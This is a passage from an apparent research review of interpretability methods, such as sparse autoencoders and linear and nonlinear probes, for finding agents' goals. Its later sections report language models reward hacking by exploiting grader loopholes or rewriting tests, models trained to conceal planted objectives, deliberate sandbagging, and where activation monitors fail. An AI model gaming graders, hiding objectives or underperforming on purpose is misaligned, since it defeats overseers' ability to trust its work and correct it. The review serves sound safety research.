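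The dictionary entries made some errors easier to find. In a probe for mentions of living rooms, one of the eight entries responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the entry for living rooms improved the probe's ranking score by 0.024 on shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues matched several other apparent advantages of SAEs, such as spotting misleading correlations, using simple methods without SAEs.

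Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same ranking on eight text tasks with the model Gemma-2-2B. SAE codes averaged 94.63% accuracy, raw activations 95.62% and sparse codes 95.79%. None of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts, so the large gain seen on artificial data remains untested on real text.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the tests researchers use to rank SAEs. The 113-task benchmark was the most reliable. Rerunning it with a new random seed changed the scores by only about 0.2%, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. But the benchmark could barely distinguish similar SAEs, which makes it hard to tell whether newer designs are catching up.

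The test most relevant to goals performed poorly as a measure of SAE quality. It trains a probe on data where two properties coincide, for example where all the doctors are men, and then removes the SAE entries for the unwanted property. This resembles separating an intended goal from a proxy. At some settings, the scores got worse as the SAE trained and were negatively correlated with how well it had recovered the true features of artificial data. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE could separate a goal from a proxy, such as a coin from a wall.

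For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the most direct comparison comes from Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 activations at each square and scored the best entry for each of the agent's next moves, alongside single channels and linear probes. The F1 scores for three of the four moves were:

| Next move | Single channel | SAE entry | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
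| Down | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The SAE had little to separate because individual channels already had clear meanings. Its best entry for target positions scored 98.0%, compared with 97.8% for the best channel. SAEs may be more useful for agents whose channels are harder to interpret.

Comparisons on labelled tasks also favour probes because they don't test a dictionary's main attraction, which is that it might reveal a goal nobody thought to label. Researchers have used dictionary features to monitor language models for reward hacking and to audit them for planted objectives, but none of the dictionaries for game-playing agents described here came from an agent known to have learned the wrong goal. An experimenter could train an SAE on the maze network's activations, using mazes that separate the cheese from the corner,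 and check whether any entry predicts the agent's choice better than Mini and colleagues' regression on distances. If one does, zeroing it should change where the agent goes without making it wander aimlessly.

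## Nonlinear probes and the evidence for nonlinear encoding

Linear probes, causal subspaces and sparse dictionaries all assume that information about a goal lies along directions in the activations. A nonlinear probe drops this assumption, usually by placing a layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, between the activations and the probe's output. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule that a nonlinear probe performing much better than a linear one indicates a nonlinear representation. This rule requires a fair comparison, and the most prominent comparison involving a goal-seeking agent was unfair to the linear probe.

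### A map decoded from a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids one step at a time. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and an instruction to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty rooms to mazes. Because the prompt specifies the goal, the study is mainly about where a target is and how the model plans to get there, and it does not look for a goal learned from reward.

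The researchers took activations from the last few tokens before the model began to reason and from the last few after it finished. Each probe received an activation vector joined to the coordinates (x, y) of one square, and classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor, or padding outside a small grid. Querying every square produces what they call a cognitive map.

Their nonlinear probe, a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. They concluded from this gap that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

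Depending on the size of the grid, the nonlinear probe labelled 83% to 99% of true goal squares as "goal" and 72% to 100% of true agent squares as "agent". Its precision was low, because it also gave these labels to neighbouring squares. This is partly due to the training data, which repeated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common. If a grid has 60 open squares and one goal, the best strategy after this balancing is to answer "goal" for any square with more than about a 1 in 61 chance of being the goal, which makes high recall easy to achieve.

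The probe's single best guess is better evidence. It was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on 15 by 15 grids, where always guessing the centre would be off by six or seven steps. The activations therefore contain the goal's approximate position, but this result doesn't show whether they encode it nonlinearly.

### Why the linear probe had to fail

The linear probe's score for class c at square (x, y) is

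s_c = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

While the experimenter queries the squares of one grid, h stays the same and only x and y change. For each class, w_c · h + b_c is therefore constant, and the score is a plane over the grid. The probe assigns each class a convex region, so if two squares get the same label, every square on the straight line between them does too. The edges of these regions are straight lines whose slopes depend only on u and v, which are fixed after training, so a different activation vector can shift the edges but can't rotate them.

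Consider three neighbouring squares in a row, at x = 1, 2 and 3. Let D(x) be the score for "wall" minus the score for "open". Since D is a constant plus a multiple of x,

D(1) + D(3) = 2 D(2)

If the outer squares are walls, D(1) and D(3) must be positive. D(2) is then positive too, so the probe cannot label the middle square as open. For the same reason, it cannot find a goal with open floor on both sides.

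The shared probe's failure does not depend on how the model encodes the grid. If the layer had one unit for each square, equal to 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise, a separate linear probe for each square would need only one nonzero weight and would make no errors. The shared probe would still fail because it would have to select the unit that matches the queried coordinates. As in the product example, this requires multiplication, here between the unit values and a function of the coordinates, which a linear probe cannot do.

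The nonlinear probe can do this selecting itself. If the activations hold the goal's column g and row r linearly, a suitable score for "goal" is

c − |x − g| − |y − r|

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), a network with four hidden units can compute this score exactly. If g and r are slightly noisy, its output will mark a blurred patch around the true goal, much like those Arghal and colleagues observed. A purely linear code for the goal's position could therefore explain why the nonlinear probe succeeded and the linear one failed.

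Some of the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes may not involve the activations. The example grids in the prompt are surrounded by a wall, which fills 40 of the 121 squares on an 11 by 11 grid. A nonlinear probe can predict this border from the coordinates and the grid size, but a linear probe can't, because the whole interior lies between wall squares. On an empty grid of this size, the rule "wall at the edge, open elsewhere" is right for 119 squares. A probe given only the coordinates and the grid size would show how much of the 75.7% depends on other information in the activations.

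### Fairer comparisons

A fair test could fit a separate linear probe for each square, or use linear regression to predict the goal's row and column from the activations. Neither test gives the probe the coordinates of a queried square, so the probe doesn't have to multiply its inputs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the original Othello study as using a separate nonlinear probe for each of the board's 64 squares.

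Arghal and colleagues do not report either test for their maps, but in an appendix they describe a similar one, in which they trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the length of the shortest path from the agent to the goal. Each state has only one such distance, so these probes did not need to choose a square.

| Probe | Stage | Average error (steps) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
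| Nonlinear | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Nonlinear | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |

The nonlinear probe has a smaller average error, but the linear probe explains more of the variance, a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. Neither measure shows the enormous gap between linear and nonlinear probes found for the maps. But these results are only weak evidence of a linear code for distance, because neither probe is very accurate and both could be relying on grid size. With random positions on open grids of these sizes, grid size alone would explain roughly a quarter of the variance in distance.

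*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the fair test, using the same model. In its 5 by 5 grids, the model discovered obstacles only when next to them, and the prompt included a running record of the squares seen so far. A linear readout of the activations at the prompt's last token classified each of the 25 squares as free, blocked or not yet seen, with separate weights for each square. It got 96.28% of squares and 72.18% of whole maps right. Always guessing each square's most common label would get about 61% of squares and no whole maps right.

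They also trained linear readouts to predict the distance to the goal from every square. On squares where a known obstacle forces a detour, these readouts beat a baseline that counted rows and columns to the goal. The baseline uses the goal's exact location, so a readout could hardly beat it without information about both the goal and the obstacles.

This removes most of the reason to think that GPT-OSS-20B stores maps nonlinearly, though it might still do so for larger grids. A 15 by 15 grid has nine times as many squares as a 5 by 5 grid, and a model might store a written record differently from a drawing. Applying separate probes for each square to the activations that Arghal and colleagues collected would allow a direct comparison.

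Such probes could still fail if the model stores a map centred on the agent, recording, for example, that the square two above the agent is a wall. To recover the contents of a fixed square, a probe would have to combine this map with the agent's position, which again requires multiplication. The experimenter should therefore also label squares by their position relative to the agent.

### Plans and patches

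Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's next ten moves. Their decoder, a small transformer, predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. They scored it by how often its first N predictions were all correct.

The best probe, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.49% using those from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, predicting 7.3% of five-move sequences correctly. Accuracy on the cognitive maps also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing the next action.

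The baseline for the plan decoder is random guessing among four moves, which gets five in a row right about 0.1% of the time. But if the goal is known only to be somewhere up and to the right, choosing randomly between those two moves gets about 3%. Much of the apparent plan may therefore be rough information about the goal's direction. For plans decoded after reasoning, the obvious baseline is predicting the moves from the reasoning text, which presumably often includes the next move.

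To check whether the decoder was solving the maze itself, they compared versions with one, two and four layers. They argue that a decoder that solved the maze should improve with size, and the four-layer version did not do consistently better than the two-layer one. This is some reassurance, but with only 3,000 training trajectories, the larger decoder may have failed to improve because it overfit. Training the same decoder on a plain encoding of the grid would show directly how well it can learn to navigate.

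The decoded maps predict the model's behaviour to some extent. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to inaccurate beliefs about the grid. However, the second figure was highest on sparse grids, at 88.4%, and fell to 37.4% in the densest mazes. Sparse grids often have two optimal moves out of four, so many mistakes would be optimal even on a wrong map. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other states would provide a baseline.

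Patching gave clearer results. On 7 by 7 grids, Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that the correct move was different. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens they had probed. Copying all layers did change it, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action.

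Copying a complete activation vector makes no assumption about linearity, so the patching results don't add evidence for a nonlinear code. A single-layer patch can fail because later tokens attend to the unedited grid, or because they already took information from it at an earlier layer. Replacing the activations at every layer just before the action replaces almost everything that determines the output, so that patch is almost certain to succeed. The patches therefore don't show whether the model uses the map that the probes decoded.

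Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe that ranked the best move first in 99.7% of the states they evaluated, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the best move in only 62.3%. Editing activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Edits worked better along directions learned from how the activations change when a square switches from free to blocked. With these, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64 of 100 test mazes instead of 58, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 30 instead of 14. As in Sokoban, the information was linearly readable, but editing along the probe's direction was a poor way to change behaviour.

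### The Othello precedent

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed for the colour of each disc in a network that predicts legal Othello moves, and mistook a linear code for a nonlinear one. They were more careful than most to check that the probe hadn't simply learned to compute the colours itself, running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

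| Network | Linear probe's error | Nonlinear probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The ranges cover the network's eight layers. The nonlinear probe had almost no advantage on the untrained network, so training had clearly made the board available, and the probe was not working it out from remaining traces of the moves. Li and colleagues inferred that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

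Nanda and colleagues showed that this inference was wrong by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours". The control had worked correctly, but it did not test whether the network's encoding was nonlinear. The nonlinear probe failed on the untrained network because that network had no linear "mine or yours" feature for the probe to multiply by whose turn it was. A nonlinear probe can therefore pass this control even when the only nonlinear step happens inside the probe.

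Editing did not reveal the mistake either, because an edit made through a nonlinear probe can evidently work on a linear code. Li and colleagues had changed the network's moves by adjusting its activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, which seemed to confirm that they had found the network's representation. Nanda and colleagues' simpler linear edit worked about as well for flipping a disc. It worked better for erasing one, with 0.02 errors per board compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

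Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that "mine" and "yours" are more than labels that happened to suit the probe. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attended only to moves by the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's, so the network's own computation uses the distinction. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached the same conclusion about the labels and found that the linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer.

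A later experiment on this kind of network comes closer to testing for goals. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. He trained a network on these games, and a linear probe then identified the player's preferred corner with 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games, because discs pile up near the favoured corner and the preference can be inferred from the board.

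Steering with the probe's direction worked only partly. Baldwin could make a move toward a new corner the network's top prediction, but the old favourite still ranked above the other legal moves, and he could not fully reverse a preference. The edit also disturbed the network's representation of the board. This network predicts other players' preferences and has none of its own, but the same problem would arise in an agent. An agent's goal influences the situations it gets into, so a probe can score very well by detecting signs of the goal in those situations.

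### Codes that are genuinely nonlinear

The idea behind linear probing is often called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong version, on which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, on which they represent some features that way. The counterexamples collected in the survey show that the strong version is false. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not represented as a direction does not contradict it. An experimenter therefore cannot use either version to predict whether a particular agent's goal will be represented linearly.

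Small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, provide one counterexample. They can mark an item's position in a sequence by the size of the activation, so items at different positions share a direction. A single memory unit is enough to show why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose the unit holds h = 2a + b, where a and b are the first and second items, each +1 or −1.

| h | First item a | Second item b |
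|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 |

The sign of h gives the first item, a. The second item alternates between its two values as h increases, so no single threshold on h classifies more than three of the four cases correctly, and a linear fit explains only 20% of its variance. A nonlinear readout can find a, subtract 2a from h, and read the second item from the remainder. Researchers call such codes "onion" representations because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

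An agent that has to remember a sequence of targets could in principle store them like this. A linear probe would then find the current target but miss the next one. The Sokoban network, which is also recurrent, used a simpler scheme, with separate channels for near and distant moves.

Linear probes can read circular codes when the labels are suitable. The survey cites evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle, so that day d has activations (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). This is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis because no single direction encodes the number of the day. But a linear probe with one class per day can classify every day correctly by using each day's position on the circle as the weights for that day. Each class's score is then the cosine of the angle between its day and the encoded day, which is highest for the correct class. Linear probes fail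 only on less suitable labels, such as the day's number from 1 to 7, or whether the day is either Monday or Thursday. If an agent encoded the direction of its target on a circle, a linear probe with classes such as "north" and "east" would find it.

The survey also lists numbers encoded as spirals, and reports that the nonlinear codes found so far are most often in a network's last layer. Some relations between facts appear to be linear only if the facts often occur together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. If this extends to agents, a goal that mattered in only a few training levels might be harder for a linear probe to read than one that mattered in many. This is speculative, since none of the survey's counterexamples comes from an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

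Failed steering is weaker evidence for nonlinear codes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why adding a fixed vector to a model's activations changes some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all. Braun found that steering works better when positive and negative examples are well separated along the vector, and when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. He suggests that the unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations. But a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own linear direction, would produce the same pattern. A linear code could also explain why the maze network's cheese vector worked in only one direction.

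### How much power to give a probe

A linear probe can be too weak, and a large network used as a probe can be too strong. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a probe of intermediate strength from the fact that the probed network's coordinates are partly arbitrary.

Suppose two networks always produce the same outputs, and each computes them as a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. If h and h* are the two hidden layers and Λ and Λ* the output weights, then Λ*h* = Λh for every input. As long as every hidden direction affects some output, one can solve for h*:

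h* = (Λ*ᵀΛ*)⁻¹Λ*ᵀ Λh

One network's hidden layer is therefore a linear transformation of the other's. If the outputs also have constant terms, the transformation can include a shift. Because the two networks behave identically, a property readable from the first should be just as readable from the second. Lee and Kondor therefore require that a family of probes still contain the same readouts after any such change of coordinates.

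They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that only polynomials up to a fixed degree satisfy both requirements. Linear probes are the first-degree case. Quadratics qualify because replacing x with mx + k turns x² into m²x² + 2mkx + k², which is still a quadratic. Absolute values do not qualify, because shifting |x| gives |x − 1|, |x − 2|, |x − 3| and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

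The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds. Adjusting the first layer of weights also lets a ReLU network with a fixed number of hidden units compensate for a change of coordinates. Such networks fail the second requirement because the sum of two of them may need twice as many units. An experimenter who defines "shallow" by the number of units can therefore keep using small networks. The symmetry is also exact only at the last hidden layer, but researchers usually look for goals in the middle of a network. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which might permit other probes.

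Quadratic probes have a practical problem too. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token at each layer, so a full quadratic probe needs about 4.15 million coefficients, compared with 2,881 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor recommend a restricted form with a single product:

score = (p · h + c₁)(q · h + c₂) + r · h + c₃

This has about 8,600 coefficients. In the example where the agent seeks the coin if ab = +1, p would select a and q would select b.

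They tested this form on subject-verb number agreement in three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied each to the subject and the verb, and fitted different readouts to the 60 resulting scores. The table shows how well each readout ranked agreeing pairs above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Single product |
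|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product scores 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear readout. The full quadratic does worse than the single product because it overfits, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data.

These gains are not evidence that the models encode agreement nonlinearly. Agreement is by definition a product of the two words' grammatical numbers, since it holds if both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor also took each subject and verb from different sentences, so the model had never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The number of each word was linearly readable from the models, and the probe combined the two. The experiment is a good demonstration of what quadratic probes can reach, but it also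 shows that a probe can compute the answer itself.

The same structure is likely to appear in probes for misgeneralized goals. Suppose an experimenter labels each level by whether the agent is pursuing the wrong target. Let a be +1 if the designers intended the coin and −1 if they intended the corner, and let b be +1 if the agent pursues the coin and −1 if it pursues the corner. The agent is wrong when ab = −1. A linear probe for "wrong goal" could fail completely even if a and b were each perfectly readable. In a similar case, Lee and Kondor looked for mismatches between whether a request was harmful and whether the model refused it. A linear readout of the two scores reached 0.906, while their product alone reached 0.976. Probing for each factor separately and comparing the answers is simpler and more informative.

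A higher-degree polynomial probe can still miss information. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle with alternating labels, and for every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 performed at chance while those of degree N were almost perfect. So a quadratic probe's failure doesn't prove that information is absent, and neither does a linear probe's. Too much flexibility can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues showed that in causal searches, a sufficiently flexible map can make a network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

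A nonlinear probe's advantage over a linear one would be much better evidence that an agent encodes its goal nonlinearly if it persisted under different labels, such as positions relative to the agent. Both probes should receive inputs that don't need to be multiplied together, since a linear probe cannot do that. The advantage should also carry over to new layouts and be larger than the one the nonlinear probe has when given only the observation. No published comparison for a goal-seeking agent appears to meet all these conditions, so the claim that agents encode their goals nonlinearly is possible but poorly supported.

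Arghal and colleagues built mazes that would suit a better test. Some have two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, possibly because keys usually matter in the games described in its training data. The model's choice of route varies, and mirroring the maze would separate a preference for the key from a preference for one side. An experimenter could train linear and nonlinear probes on activations from before the reasoning begins, without giving either probe coordinates, and see which better predicts the route.

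## Probes for objectives in language models trained by reinforcement learning

GPT-OSS-20B received its goal square in the prompt, but an objective that a language model learns from reward is harder to identify. In this training, a grader (a program or another model) scores each answer. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, the model earns the same reward for doing what users want as for producing what the grader will accept. The same is true of the question-answering system that Friedl and colleagues consider.

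A flawed grader can reward behavior that the model's designers don't want. For example, a coding model might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which is a form of *reward hacking*. This isn't goal misgeneralization if training rewarded the behavior. But a model that has learned to pursue the grader's approval could keep doing so in situations where its designers want something else.

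### What a model learns about its grader

The best evidence for a linear readout comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, against flawed tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests, which was not used to compute the reward, its pass rate peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

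Beigi and colleagues looked for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader would accept it, and identifying the loophole it uses. They found a direction for each one as follows:

1. Show the model a fixed set of problems with solutions already written, and ask about one of the abilities.
2. Save the activations at the last token of the question, before the model answers.
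3. Have two other language models score the answer from 0 to 5.
4. Average the activations for answers that scored at least 4, and subtract the average for answers that scored at most 1.

They computed the directions at step 200 of training and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. In the ranking scores below, 0.5 is chance.

| Ability | Ranking score | Score on a loophole left out of the fit | Step when decodable | Step when answers show it |
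|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 0.86 | 0.82 | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the grader | 0.90 | 0.86 | 43 | 47 |
| Identifying the loophole | 0.85 | 0.81 | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance, and a direction for coding success predicted the answers less well. The controls did not include an observation baseline, meaning a classifier that reads only the text. Such a classifier might predict many of the same answers, because the loopholes are visible in the solutions' code. The comparison across checkpoints partly fills this gap, since the text was the same each time. But a direction from step 200 might also fit an early checkpoint badly because the model's representations changed between the two.

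The labels come from the model's own answers, so the probe predicts how the model will answer when asked. Beigi and colleagues removed all three directions to test whether they matter when the model writes code. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction cut it to 44%. However, removing the three directions also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and ordinary failures became more common. The removal seems to have made the model worse at satisfying the grader by any method.

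The study also forecast hacking, using the model's answers rather than its activations. The score was the share of hacked solutions for which the answers showed all three abilities. Checkpoints that had a high score but hacked less than 5% of the time averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later. Checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

Another experiment suggests that this score measures knowledge rather than an objective. Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 73%. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had kept its knowledge of the loopholes while it wasn't using them. This resembles the toy platform game, where a probe for the coin's position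 is perfect whether the agent chases the coin or ignores it. Tracking the activations through the same switch could reveal a direction whose score falls and rises with the hack rate, which would be a better candidate for the objective.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises related signals that Anthropic found in its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor on the activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore seems to use this information, though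 a model with the goal of helping its users might also earn less reward if it lost information about how the grader worked.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Other researchers have trained probes to catch reward hacking as it happens. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. A language model labelled most of them by whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a rewritten test or a hard-coded answer, and a simple rule labelled the rest. Their monitor computes a weighted sum of the activations at every token the model generates, then averages the eight highest scores. It scored 0.987 at ranking attempts with shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem.

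A classifier that saw only 22 simple features of the finished files scored 0.985. As in Craftax, this near-tie alone would be little evidence of what the activations add. But when Jiang and colleagues combined the file features with three readouts of the activations, the score was 0.997, so the activations carry some information that those file features lack. The activations are also available before the files are finished, and the monitor already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's last turn.

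The monitor's performance depended heavily on how its training examples were labeled. On problems where the model could edit the tests, only 333 of 2,478 attempted shortcuts fooled the grader. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same monitor with only those successes as positive examples and labeled the failed attempts the same way as honest work, its score for detecting attempts fell from 0.981 to 0.650. The score for a simpler readout of the activations fell from 0.962 to 0.303, which means it usually ranked attempted shortcuts below honest solutions.

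Monitors trained without examples of one kind of shortcut still detected it with a score of 0.99 when it was in the solution, but scored only 0.76 to 0.82 when it involved tampering with the tests. In a new coding environment, the eight-token monitor scored 0.634, while a version that learned how much weight to give each token scored 0.917. Cross-validation on the original data had favoured the eight-token version, so it was a poor guide to which monitor would transfer.

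These monitors detect a behaviour that different objectives can produce. The prompts in the study encouraged shortcuts, and one told the model that its only goal was to make the tests print a success message. A model that then deletes a test may be following its instructions. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The detectors worked about as well on data without the permissive language, so they were not just detecting that language, but this doesn't show why the model cheated. A model whose only objective is passing the grader may also write honest code when that is the easiest way to pass, and a monitor for shortcuts should then give it a low score.

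In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features to tell which copy had produced a text, so each label described a whole model instead of a single answer. They tested the classifier on further copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking. Its F1 scores, measured against a language model's judgements of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families.

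The two copies could differ in tone, length or anything else that distinguished their training data, so telling them apart may not be any closer to detecting an objective. Both copies also learned from examples rather than from reward. The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each copy hacked. If 80% of a copy's answers were hacks, labelling every answer a hack would give an F1 score of 0.89.

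### Larger probes and more data

A linear probe that performs poorly may simply need more training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on examples of false statements, then used the probes to detect when an agent was working on a secret side task. Performance was still improving at the full training set of 153,000 examples.

Larger probes clearly helped on Kimi K3, one of the biggest models. A linear probe scored 0.89, a small nonlinear network scored 0.94, and two probes that read many tokens and layers together scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all four kinds scored within 0.05 of one another. Only the comparison between the linear probe and the small nonlinear network changes the probe's flexibility while keeping its input the same, so these results are mostly evidence that reading more of the network helps, and they give little support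 to the idea that the information is nonlinear at any one place.

### Models with a planted objective

Nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary model, so labels for a probe have to come from the model's behaviour or statements, and the probe may learn to predict those instead. If researchers plant an objective, they can compare the probe's output with the known objective. They can also plant different objectives in copies of the same model, which provides the variation in labels that a single agent lacks. They could then fit a probe on some copies and test it on another whose objective was not in the probe's training data.

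The best-known example comes from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which grade responses in place of human raters, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. According to Højmark and colleagues, the original researchers used invented documents to instill beliefs about which responses reward models score highly, and the model then acted on those beliefs.

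AI systems now do some of the auditing. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025) built agents that uncovered a model's planted goal. Another of their agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The largest comparison of methods, *AuditBench* (2026), covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent did best with tools that use a second model to generate varied prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that tools for reading or editing activations, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, did not improve its performance. This may partly reflect the test, since all the planted behaviours show up in conversation if the auditor finds the right prompt, which favours conversational tools. They would lose that advantage with an objective that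 appears only in rare circumstances.

The evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the team trying to identify models that deliberately underperformed did not use them, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, researchers who knew the answers applied existing autoencoders to two of the models. They found features that an auditor might have taken as weak evidence of deliberate errors, but disagreed about whether the autoencoders would have helped during the game.

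*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted everything an existing dictionary could reconstruct from the activations and trained a new sparse autoencoder on the remainder. They then ranked its features by how much more active they were on text that expressed the objective than on control text. The texts that most activated the top features explicitly mentioned the objective. Suppressing such features reduced the rate at which the models expressed their objectives from 100% to zero.

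This shows that a dictionary can identify a planted objective without labels for individual features. But the ranking needed prompts that already brought out the objective, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. The features may also represent the topic more than the aim, since a model with no feature for mousse can't promote mousse, whatever its aim. Suppressing the features while the model read the prompt had no effect, even with a much stronger edit, which is consistent with the features controlling what the model is writing at the moment. An objective such as "satisfy the grader" has no characteristic vocabulary and would probably be harder to find.

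A model may also not have learned what its makers tried to teach it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to hold particular beliefs and found limited evidence that they held them. One model was supposed to believe that its user was female, yet in unfamiliar situations it assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a probe doesn't detect the intended belief in such a model, the probe may be right. Cooney and colleagues trained their own models to imitate edited transcripts, so a probe that works on them might still miss an objective that a model learned from reward.

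### Whom the model follows

When nobody deliberately gave the model an objective, an experimenter can create a situation where the candidate objectives lead to different behavior and see which one the model pursues. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues do it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

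Both copies then write code. If R is the share of solutions that use list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader wants them, users don't) − logit R(users want them, grader doesn't)

where logit R is R expressed as log-odds. The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents because a capable model might recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test.

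The documents have to describe both sides. In earlier trials that described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions. It used list comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

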